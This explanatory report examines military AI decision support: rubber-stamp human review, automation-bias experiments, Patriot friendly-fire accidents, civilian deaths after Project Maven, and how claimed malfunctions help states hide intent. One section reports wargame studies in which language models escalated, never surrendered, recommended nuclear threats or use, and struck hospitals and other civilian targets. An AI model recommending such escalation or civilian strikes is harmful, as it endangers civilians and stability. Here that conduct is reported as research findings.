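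Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, whoever set the threshold mattered more than the reviewer. That person determined how many people were on the list and, roughly, how many of them were there by mistake. A human made this decision, but did not have to consider any individual on the list to make it.

### Experiments on trust in machine advice

Fears of rubber-stamping are usually based on automation bias, the uncritical acceptance of a machine's output. Psychologists have also documented the opposite, algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. Several experiments have tried to find out which is more common in military decisions.

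The largest study is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), by Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon's last update of its autonomous weapons directive, and Lauren Kahn. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples were representative, except that those from Russia and China covered only city dwellers.

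Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and trained and others as still in testing. The advice was randomly correct or incorrect.

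Participants changed their answer 23 percent of the time, and the most persuasive adviser was a well-trained human. Among those advised by AI, people with little background in the technology changed their answer in about 20 percent of cases, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that more knowledge corrects this.

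These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias when they gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. For the main comparison, they used only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first choice in the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information for a correct answer.

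| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Switched to a wrong answer from the AI | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Rejected a correct answer from the AI | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The last two rows are shares of all disagreements with the AI, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that the chance of following the AI when it was wrong was higher, at 18.2 percent for the public and 8.3 percent for the cadets. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and background in AI. They suspect military training explains the gap but cannot prove it. Both groups rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, though some people may have rejected advice because they trusted their first answer rather than because they distrusted the AI.

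Experienced personnel may also be wary of algorithms. *Black Box Warfare*, a study summarised in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky describes what is evidently the same research, which he conducted with two colleagues. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, but the difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

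Other research has found the opposite. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which people had to tell enemy fighters from civilians in images that left them uncertain. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random.

The experiments therefore contradict the claim that soldiers automatically defer to machines, but they do not show that reviewers would resist bad advice in a working headquarters. In the aircraft task, participants studied a picture and formed an opinion before they heard from the AI. A reviewer who has only the software's proposal to go on is in a weaker position. Kahn and colleagues also could not test errors of omission, such as failing to look for a school because no warning appeared on the screen. No participant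 had a superior demanding more targets, a pressure that one of the Israeli officers described to reporters.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

Psychology can explain why a reviewer gives in, but it can't settle how much influence counts as control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) use ideas from the philosophy of free will to answer that question. They argue that a person who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is in the loop but lacks meaningful control, and they propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

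The first condition, which they call tracking, is that the whole system, including its people, screens and software, must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. One can test this by imagining different facts. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and adjust its behaviour, and if there were none, it would have to detect that too.

A program with a good record can still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. A targeting program might similarly identify fighters by how much they move around and how many people they call, and then mark an aid worker who does the same.

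The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be the person who approves the strike. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, yet we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

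Both conditions can be applied to the 20 teams. Suppose the suspected fighter has given his phone to a cousin who lives in the marked house with his children. With 29 minutes and fresh video, a team would probably see the children and reject the target or refer it to a lawyer. With under six minutes and only the software's summary, the team would approve the strike whether or not the children were there. Tracking therefore fails, even though several people approved the attack.

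Tracing may fail too, because each person involved has only part of what it requires. The reviewers know others will hold them responsible, but they don't understand how the software rates a target. The engineers know where it tends to go wrong but assume the teams will catch the errors. The commander who ordered 5,000 targets a day feels responsible for the operation but overestimates the software.

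If the commander knew the error rate and knew that the review time had fallen to six minutes, responsibility can be traced to her. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a commander who knowingly uses an unsuitable weapon for an unlawful attack still has meaningful control, because the weapon serves her reasons, however bad they are. By the same logic, a commander who deliberately accepted hundreds of mistaken strikes for speed could be in control even though her reviewers were not. An attack can be under meaningful control in this sense, with someone answerable for it, and still be unlawful.

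Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must decide for each context whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. A review that never changes anything would fail their theory's conditions for control, but those conditions don't specify whether ten minutes per target is enough.

### Was human review any better before AI?

Defenders of decision-support systems can reply that human review was hurried and unreliable long before AI. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues recount that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead. If they had deferred to the system, everyone on board would have survived.

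The reply is right that removing software does not guarantee careful judgment, but it leaves out the number of targets. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, more than 180 times as many. Humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find or strike every one. He fears that AI will remove this practical restraint even if every target is lawful, though his argument is theoretical, not empirical. When some of the targets are mistaken, generating more of them also multiplies the errors. A flaw in one program can also recur across thousands of proposals, whereas human analysts are more likely to make different mistakes.

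A more promising reply is that better design and training can restore judgment. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal in which software handles technical details and people spend the time saved on larger questions, such as compliance with the law. The cadets' results partly support training. On design, Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the best remedies for automation bias make users verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

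More accurate software may make reviewers less careful. A review of earlier experiments, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong.

The headquarters with 20 teams could adopt several of these remedies. Reviewers could record their own assessment before seeing the software's rating, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. The headquarters could make rejecting a target at least as easy as approving it. Supervisors could add known false targets to the queue, remove them before any strike, and count how many the teams approved. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, with fake images of weapons.

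None of these measures gives reviewers more time. To spend 29 minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day, the headquarters would need 100 teams instead of 20. Otherwise, it would have to leave 4,000 targets unreviewed each day and not attack them. The British principle that legality and ethics must speed up operations and never constrain them seems to rule out the second option.

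## Accidents, civilian harm and escalation that nobody intended

Poor human review does the most damage when the software is wrong, and software is more likely to be wrong in conditions that its makers never tested. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) call this brittleness. A model's performance can drop rapidly when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. Their example is a model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that no binding standards govern how states validate such systems, so the military that wants a weapon largely decides whether to test it in unfamiliar conditions before using it.

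Operators can do little about a brittle design once it is in the field. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the American policy group ARI, therefore favours certification before the military awards a contract, so that commanders know where a system is likely to fail.

### Two Patriot accidents in 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, shows how such failures happen. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units twice shot down allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

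In the first accident, on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked whether it answered an electronic identification signal, and fired when it did not.

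The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong by then. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the second, unencrypted code that coalition aircraft also used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

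The classification criteria were also too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and an aircraft coming in to land fit them. The British inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, but the army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. The American inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The crew had the authority to hold fire but almost no independent evidence to give them a reason to.

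After this accident, commanders kept the launchers on standby to get a second look before any shot. But on 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Accounts of how this happened differ. Hawley, a psychologist, led the army's efforts to improve operators' vigilance after the accidents. Drawing on that work in *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that radar interference created a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused a launch. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none, and hit the jet.

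The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported an official summary that instead describes two batteries and a command centre all mistaking the jet for a missile. Their reports made one another more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. On both accounts, the people involved wrongly believed there was a missile. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, but Central Command decided against disciplinary action. Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted.

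The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on what one counts. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, compared nine engagements of enemy missiles with 41,000 coalition flights. American Patriot units fired on friendly aircraft twice, which is about once per 20,000 flights but 18 percent of the units' 11 engagements. When real targets are rare, even very rare false alarms can make up a large share of all alarms. The panel found that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but not airspace with many friendly aircraft.

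The rules did not prevent this mismatch. Hawley explains that systems like the Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered this requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The army originally told crews not to use automatic mode. After the Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the army came to rely on that mode while reducing crews' experience and training. Both practices could meet the undefined requirement. Hawley had warned against the later one in a 1992 paper.

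More human control would not have solved everything. The Patriots engaged all nine threatening missiles, none of which caused damage or deaths. After the second accident, crews needed air force authorisation, which Hawley says often takes too long to get when a ballistic missile is coming. Luckily, no more missiles came. A more useful rule might have allowed automatic mode only against missile attacks, and only when a battery had working communications and the right identification codes.

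Such accidents still happen. In December 2024 the US Navy cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down one of the Navy's own F/A-18s. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown to many problems, some of them systemic.

### How scale can outweigh accuracy

People who err in 2 percent of 1,000 attacks make 20 errors, while a machine that errs in 1 percent of 10,000 attacks makes 100. The machine has half the error rate but makes five times as many errors because it allows ten times as many attacks.

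The number of errors is the number of attacks multiplied by the error rate. A machine that halves the error rate reduces the number of errors only if the army attacks less than twice as often as before. An army making 10,000 attacks would have to cut its error rate to 0.2 percent to keep the total at 20 errors.

Recent wars have involved so many attacks that even a low error rate could mean many mistaken strikes. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day, in a campaign that used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets. A hypothetical error rate of 1 percent, which is not an estimate for this campaign, would mean more than 130 mistaken strikes.

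The calculation leaves out what the additional attacks achieve. If they replace the shelling of whole neighbourhoods or end a war months earlier, civilians could be safer despite more errors. If they hit minor targets that the army would once have ignored, they add to the harm to civilians. Errors also differ in severity, since a missile that hits an empty warehouse does less harm than one that hits a block of flats.

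Humanitarian law requires an attacker to judge the expected harm of each attack, but it doesn't limit the number of attacks or the total number of mistakes. An army could improve every decision and still kill more civilians by accident if it attacked more often.

### Early AI-assisted strikes in Somalia

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven Smart System, began in 2017 with software that detected people and vehicles in drone video. In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) uses reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson to date Maven's arrival at an airbase in Somalia to December 2017. This date makes it possible to compare American strikes in the two years before and after.

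Airwars counts strikes and casualties from official statements, news reports, social media and military documents (The Intercept, 2020). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the new figures. The last row of the table follows from the first two.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
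| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths reflects the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but the numbers are so small that this could easily be chance.

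Maven's role in this is also unclear. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The government relaxed those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and made more use of contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian deaths without any AI.

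Units that had Maven did not always use it. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found that it sometimes helped, although more than half of its detections were wrong. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, so outsiders cannot tell which ones used Maven.

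*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the Intercept's version of the analysis, concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is correct, but these figures could hardly have provided such evidence. They show that harm was greater after the military introduced AI, but they don't show that AI caused the increase.

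A strike in Syria shows more clearly how detection can lead to harm. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi says the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Two died, and the survivor lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If Shabibi is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that was not a military target.

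### Fast systems on both sides

Two opposing systems can cause a disaster even if only one makes a mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an autonomous patrol on a tense border that misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire. If the other side also had automatic weapons, its sensors would detect real incoming fire and its software would attack the source. The patrol would then detect a heavier attack, which would seem to confirm its original reading, and it would call in more weapons. If each response took ten seconds, the two systems could make 30 responses in the five minutes it might take to brief a minister.

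Armies can test their own weapons, but they don't know exactly how an enemy's software will react. Rules could reduce the danger by requiring a human decision before a weapon fires across a border, or a pause after a few shots. None of the international texts contains such a binding limit, and forces that want to act quickly have a reason to avoid one.

The military example is hypothetical, but something similar has happened in finance. On 6 May 2010, automated selling helped push American share prices down by several percent within minutes. The market began to recover after an exchange's software paused trading in one important futures contract for five seconds. Two hostile armies have no equivalent authority that can impose a pause on both. But drones need time to fly and eventually run out of ammunition, so a military spiral would probably be slower.

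### Escalation before leaders can intervene

A weapon can draw a country into a confrontation before its leaders know what has happened. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado didn't need a superior's approval, because the rules allowed it to fire in self-defence. If the aircraft had belonged to a neutral country, that one-minute decision could have started an international crisis. This is more likely when the rules are vague about which decisions a machine or a junior operator may make without approval.

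False alarms have also occurred in much more dangerous systems. Scharre (2018) recounts in *Army of None* that a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Soviet forces were already on alert, having shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the warning and correctly reported it as a malfunction. An automatic response would have given him no chance to act on his doubt.

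According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear powers have promised, in varying terms, that people will make any decision to launch a nuclear attack. These promises concern the final decision, so software could still influence how leaders understand an attack and which responses they consider.

### Language models in crisis and targeting simulations

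Researchers have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose a public signal and a private action without knowing the other's choice. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

No model ever gave in or withdrew, although the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did occur. Deadlines also changed the results sharply. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75 percent of those with a deadline, while Claude's win rate fell from 100 to 33 percent. An army that tested these models only without deadlines would have learned little about how they perform under time pressure.

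Payne also built accidents into the games. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told it was an accident. If a rival's autonomous weapon misfired, a government would also be unsure whether the action was deliberate, and a state could exploit that uncertainty by presenting a deliberate attack as an accident.

Jensen and colleagues tested models on single decisions instead of whole games. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about nuclear escalation, and posed each version of a question five times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's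 nuclear recommendations were for threats. Since two of the five options were nuclear, choosing at random would have produced 40 percent.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, although the runs differed only in the order of the options. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. This might reflect a sensible judgment about North Korea's situation or a stereotype in the training data, and the test does not distinguish between the two.

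In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns and chose from 30 actions, including strikes on military bases, power stations and hospitals. Drinkall counted the strikes on purely civilian targets.

| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one |
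|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth |

In these results too, a low rate of strikes adds up over many actions. If six countries each take three actions per turn, a simulation contains 252 actions. LLaMA's average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation is only 1.4 percent of that, yet most of its simulations included at least one. Drinkall also assigned each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected number of deaths, based on a few past attacks. The average for the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 deaths in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

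These percentages do not predict how often a model would recommend an unlawful or nuclear attack in a real war. The researchers wrote the lists of options, and a model that must choose from a list that includes a refugee camp may behave differently from one that drafts its own plan. Real advisers also work with staff, lawyers and allies who can object. All the tests used general-purpose models, and newer or specially trained ones may do better or worse. The researchers did not compare any model's answers with its performance in an actual operation.

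Simulations are more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often those weaknesses will cause harm. A model that gives different answers to the same question in a quiet test has not been shown to be reliable enough to advise in a crisis. Comparing models with people would also help. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, although the experts' decisions in that game did not put anyone's life at risk either.

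### Could precise systems spare civilians?

Supporters of military AI point out that people already kill civilians by mistake and that software might prevent some of those deaths. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022) used thousands of incidents to identify the errors behind them. In one incident, a pilot matched information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. A program that compared the two locations might have warned the pilot in time.

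Nobody knows whether Maven would have detected the ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul, because the military did not use the software in that strike. Kraus describes a Maven team member who went further than the evidence, arguing that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the main problem is the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, not AI. If so, the same software could save lives or multiply mistakes, depending on how careful the process is. The case for AI is probably strongest for programs that only warn that civilians may be present. Such a program cannot add a wrong target to a list, although crews might become careless when it gives no warning.

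Armed forces could test a warning program on recordings of past strikes with known outcomes, counting how many fatal mistakes it would have flagged and how many lawful attacks it would have needlessly stopped. The recordings should include places and weather that the developers did not use in training.

To judge AI systems in use, investigators would need a record of every strike. It should show whether AI proposed or checked the target, what the reviewers saw and changed, which rules applied, and how many civilians were killed or injured, according to an independent investigation. Researchers could then compare similar strikes with and without AI under the same rules. They would need to measure total civilian harm as well as harm per strike, because one can rise while the other falls.

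Researchers would also need data on many more strikes than took place in Somalia. If AI reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from 20 to 15 percent, they would need about 900 strikes with AI and 900 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards.

Even the record of when AI was used is unreliable. In February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The strikes killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. Yet according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), Central Command later said it "did not know" about the use of AI in the strikes.

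## How autonomy helps a state hide what it intended

Automated weapons sometimes hit the wrong target by accident, so a government that attacks on purpose can claim that its attack was also an accident. The victim must then judge what the attacker intended before deciding how to respond. Autonomy can make that judgment harder because it makes a false claim of malfunction more believable, lets officials build the decision to attack into technical settings instead of giving an order, and leaves outsiders unsure whether a person or a machine chose the target.

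### Calling an attack a malfunction

Governments used malfunction as an excuse before they had autonomous weapons. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane over the Black Sea. Russia blamed a "technical malfunction", and Britain's Ministry of Defence publicly accepted this. The BBC's *Rogue Russian pilot tried to shoot down RAF aircraft in 2022* cites three Western defence sources who said the pilot had fired two missiles because he believed he had permission, and that the first had simply missed. Associated Press (2023) adds in its summary that he had received an ambiguous command from the ground and that his co-pilot tried to stop him.

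Russia's leaders had apparently not planned this attack, so the excuse concealed a pilot's decision. The other account emerged because the British plane could intercept Russian communications. With an autonomous drone, there would be no argument between pilots to intercept, so investigators would depend heavily on its computer, which may be destroyed or encrypted.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argues that no algorithm can get every ethical decision right, and that a government could misuse this result to pass off a violation as an unavoidable exception.

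Vague rules make it easier for a state to blame its software. If states had agreed that a person must be able to recall any armed drone near a border, a government that blamed its software for acting alone would be admitting a breach. Without such a rule, it would be admitting only to bad luck. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, asks the separate question of whether a malfunction also excuses a state in law.

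### Putting the decision in the settings

A commander can cause an attack without ordering it, by choosing where a weapon searches, what is on its target list, and how closely an object must match a profile. Suppose a government wants to frighten people into leaving a town. Its drones attack vehicles that their software rates as at least 90 percent likely to be military. In one week they hit 100 vehicles, including five civilian ones. The government lowers the threshold to 70 percent, and the next week they hit 180 vehicles, including 45 civilian ones.

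The change has added 40 civilian vehicles to the total, yet no document contains an order to attack civilians. The file contains a new number and perhaps a note that the drones were missing too many army trucks. Whoever wrote that note could even have been honest, which is one reason criminal intent is so hard to prove.

Experiments suggest that people find it easier to ask for wrongdoing when they don't have to spell it out. In *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, participants delegated tasks in which cheating paid, and they asked for more cheating when they didn't have to tell the machine exactly what to do. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, more than 80 percent cheated when they only set the machine a goal, while people who had to write explicit rules cheated less. Setting a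 threshold for an autonomous weapon is the kind of indirect instruction that made cheating easier, though cheating in an experiment is far from killing civilians, and armies have lawyers and superiors who might object.

Settings can also be better evidence than a spoken order if someone keeps dated copies and a record of who changed them.

### Concealing whether the weapon was autonomous

A weapon looks the same whether an operator or software controls it, and its wreckage may be consistent with either explanation. A government can therefore choose which explanation to give after an attack. If other countries condemn it for letting a machine kill people, it can say that an operator was in control. If the weapon hits a neutral country's port, it can say that a software error was responsible.

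*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates three findings about an AI-run cyber operation: whose system acted, who deployed it, and who commanded the deployment. Proving one does not prove the others. Investigators who prove all three may still not know the purpose, because a commander who admits sending a drone may deny having meant it to go where it went.

### How accidents protect an attacker

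Suppose that over ten years a rival makes ten deliberate strikes and one accidental strike occurs. If the two kinds look alike, the probability that a given strike was deliberate is 10/11, or about 91 percent. In general, with *d* deliberate and *a* accidental strikes over the same period, the probability is *d*/(*d* + *a*).

Suppose the victim retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure that a strike was deliberate. In the table, deliberate strikes stay at one a year while the number of accidents varies.

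| Accidents a year | Probability that a strike was deliberate | Does the victim retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | Yes |
| 0.33 | 75% | No |
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 3 | 25% | No |

Once accidents reach one every three years, the attacker is safe from retaliation, although it attacks as often as before. With one accident a year, it could even make three deliberate strikes a year before the probability that a given strike was deliberate reaches 75 percent. A state with unreliable weapons therefore has more cover, and a little less reason to fix them.

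Genuine accidents cause the opposite problem. When accidents are rare, the victim is 91 percent sure that each strike was deliberate, so it retaliates after accidents too. An honest government can explain that the strike was an accident, but a dishonest one would say the same. A different threshold doesn't solve this. If accidents happen once a year and the victim retaliates whenever it is more than 40 percent sure that a strike was deliberate, it punishes every attack, but half of its retaliation is for accidents.

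The victim needs evidence that distinguishes a deliberate attack from an accident. A drone that crosses 50 kilometres of empty fields and hits the only ammunition depot probably didn't get there by chance. If that result is ten times as likely in a deliberate attack as in an accident, it raises the probability that the attack was deliberate from an initial 50 percent to 91 percent.

The example is much simpler than a real crisis. New weapons have no long accident record, and governments keep much of what they know secret, so one adviser might reasonably put the probability at 40 percent and another at 90. A third party may also have caused the strike. In a letter published by Senator Gallego's office (2026), the senator wrote that someone might trick American weapons into an incident so that an ally would restrict American use of its bases or airspace.

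### The drones that entered Poland

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, drones flew into Poland during a large Russian attack on Ukraine. Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Nobody has shown that the drones chose their own targets, and most carried no explosives. The dispute is over whether Russia sent them into Poland on purpose.

The United Nations' *Poland Airspace Breach Sparks Security Council Emergency Meeting as Allies Vow Defense* records conflicting accounts of the breach. Poland's representative told the Security Council, "We know that it was not a mistake." Russia denied any intention to attack targets in Poland and argued that its drones had a range of 700 kilometres and could not have reached the country. Belarus said that Ukrainian countermeasures had thrown Russian drones off course and that it had warned Poland of their approach. The Polish military confirmed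 the warning.

Governments friendly to Poland disagreed about whether Russian drones had entered the country by mistake. Germany's defence minister, Boris Pistorius, saw no evidence of a navigation error, according to Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake*. President Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake", a suggestion Prime Minister Donald Tusk publicly rejected (Notes from Poland, 2025). The American delegate at the Security Council condemned the violation, whether it happened "intentionally or otherwise", avoiding the question of intent. The UN's political affairs chief said the organisation could not verify any of the claims (DiCarlo, 2025, *Remarks to the Security Council on Threats to International Peace and Security*).

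Polish military prosecutors closed their investigation in October 2026. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reported that they had found more than 30 drones in 27 places, compared with the first official count of 19. The flight paths led back to mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and in occupied territory, but the prosecutors could not establish who had ordered or directed the operation. Their conclusion about the motive is classified. According to the newspaper, they lean towards a deliberate test of Polish procedures that was also meant to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles.

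The number of drones makes separate technical faults very unlikely. If these drones were among the 415 Russia reportedly launched at the time, about 7 percent of that total ended up in Poland. If each drone had an independent 1 percent chance of straying, about four would have strayed. Jamming is a better innocent explanation because it can divert many drones at once. Some of the drones contained SIM cards from Polish phone companies, which suggests that someone had prepared them for use within reach of Polish networks, though not necessarily that night. The public evidence makes a deliberate test more likely than an accident, but outsiders can't examine the part of the file that might settle the question.

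Drones with ordinary navigation can already leave this much doubt, and drones that choose their own routes or targets would add another innocent explanation. On 17 September 2026, Poland's operational commander authorised F-16 pilots in advance to shoot down a fast-approaching object if it crossed the border, according to Großwald's *Poland Issues Pre-Authorised Shoot-Down Order for Jet Drone at Border* (2026). The object came down four kilometres short of the border. Such an order protects the country without requiring it to know the sender's intention, but it doesn't help the government decide whether to punish the sender.

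### Repeated accidents and failed denials

A sceptic can object that nobody will believe the excuse of error for long. If a country's drones are known to stray by accident about once a year on average, the chance of five or more doing so in a single year is about 0.4 percent. Accidents should also hit fields and forests more often than radar stations. Latvia's delegate told the Security Council that Russian craft had entered the airspace of all three Baltic states within the past year, which makes each new claim of error a little harder to accept.

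This objection limits the strategy but does not defeat it. If an attacker carries out fewer than three deliberate strikes per accident, the victim can never be certain enough about any single strike, even if it is sure that some were deliberate. The pattern also takes time to appear, so the excuse works best for the first few attacks with a new weapon.

Denials often fail to convince anyone. In *Crisis of Secrecy*, de Buchet (2025) argues that investigators using public sources have made most Russian denials implausible since the annexation of Crimea in 2014, but also finds that this loss of secrecy has given Russia new ways to operate below the threshold of armed conflict with NATO. Cormac and Aldrich (2018), in *Grey is the new black*, call the practice "implausible deniability". According to the summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Misperceptions of Covert Action*, covert action does not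 end when denials become implausible, and states have often got away with operations they merely refuse to acknowledge.

A denial can therefore work even if nobody believes it, because it gives a government that doesn't want to respond a reason not to. The British reaction in 2022 may be an example. The Ministry of Defence accepted the malfunction story but may have doubted it, since the crew of the surveillance plane could probably hear the Russian exchange.

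### When ambiguity prevents a war

Ambiguity can also let each side avoid a fight that neither wants, as Britain's acceptance of the Russian story suggests. If Britain had publicly accused Russia of trying to kill up to 30 British personnel, both governments would have found it harder to back down.

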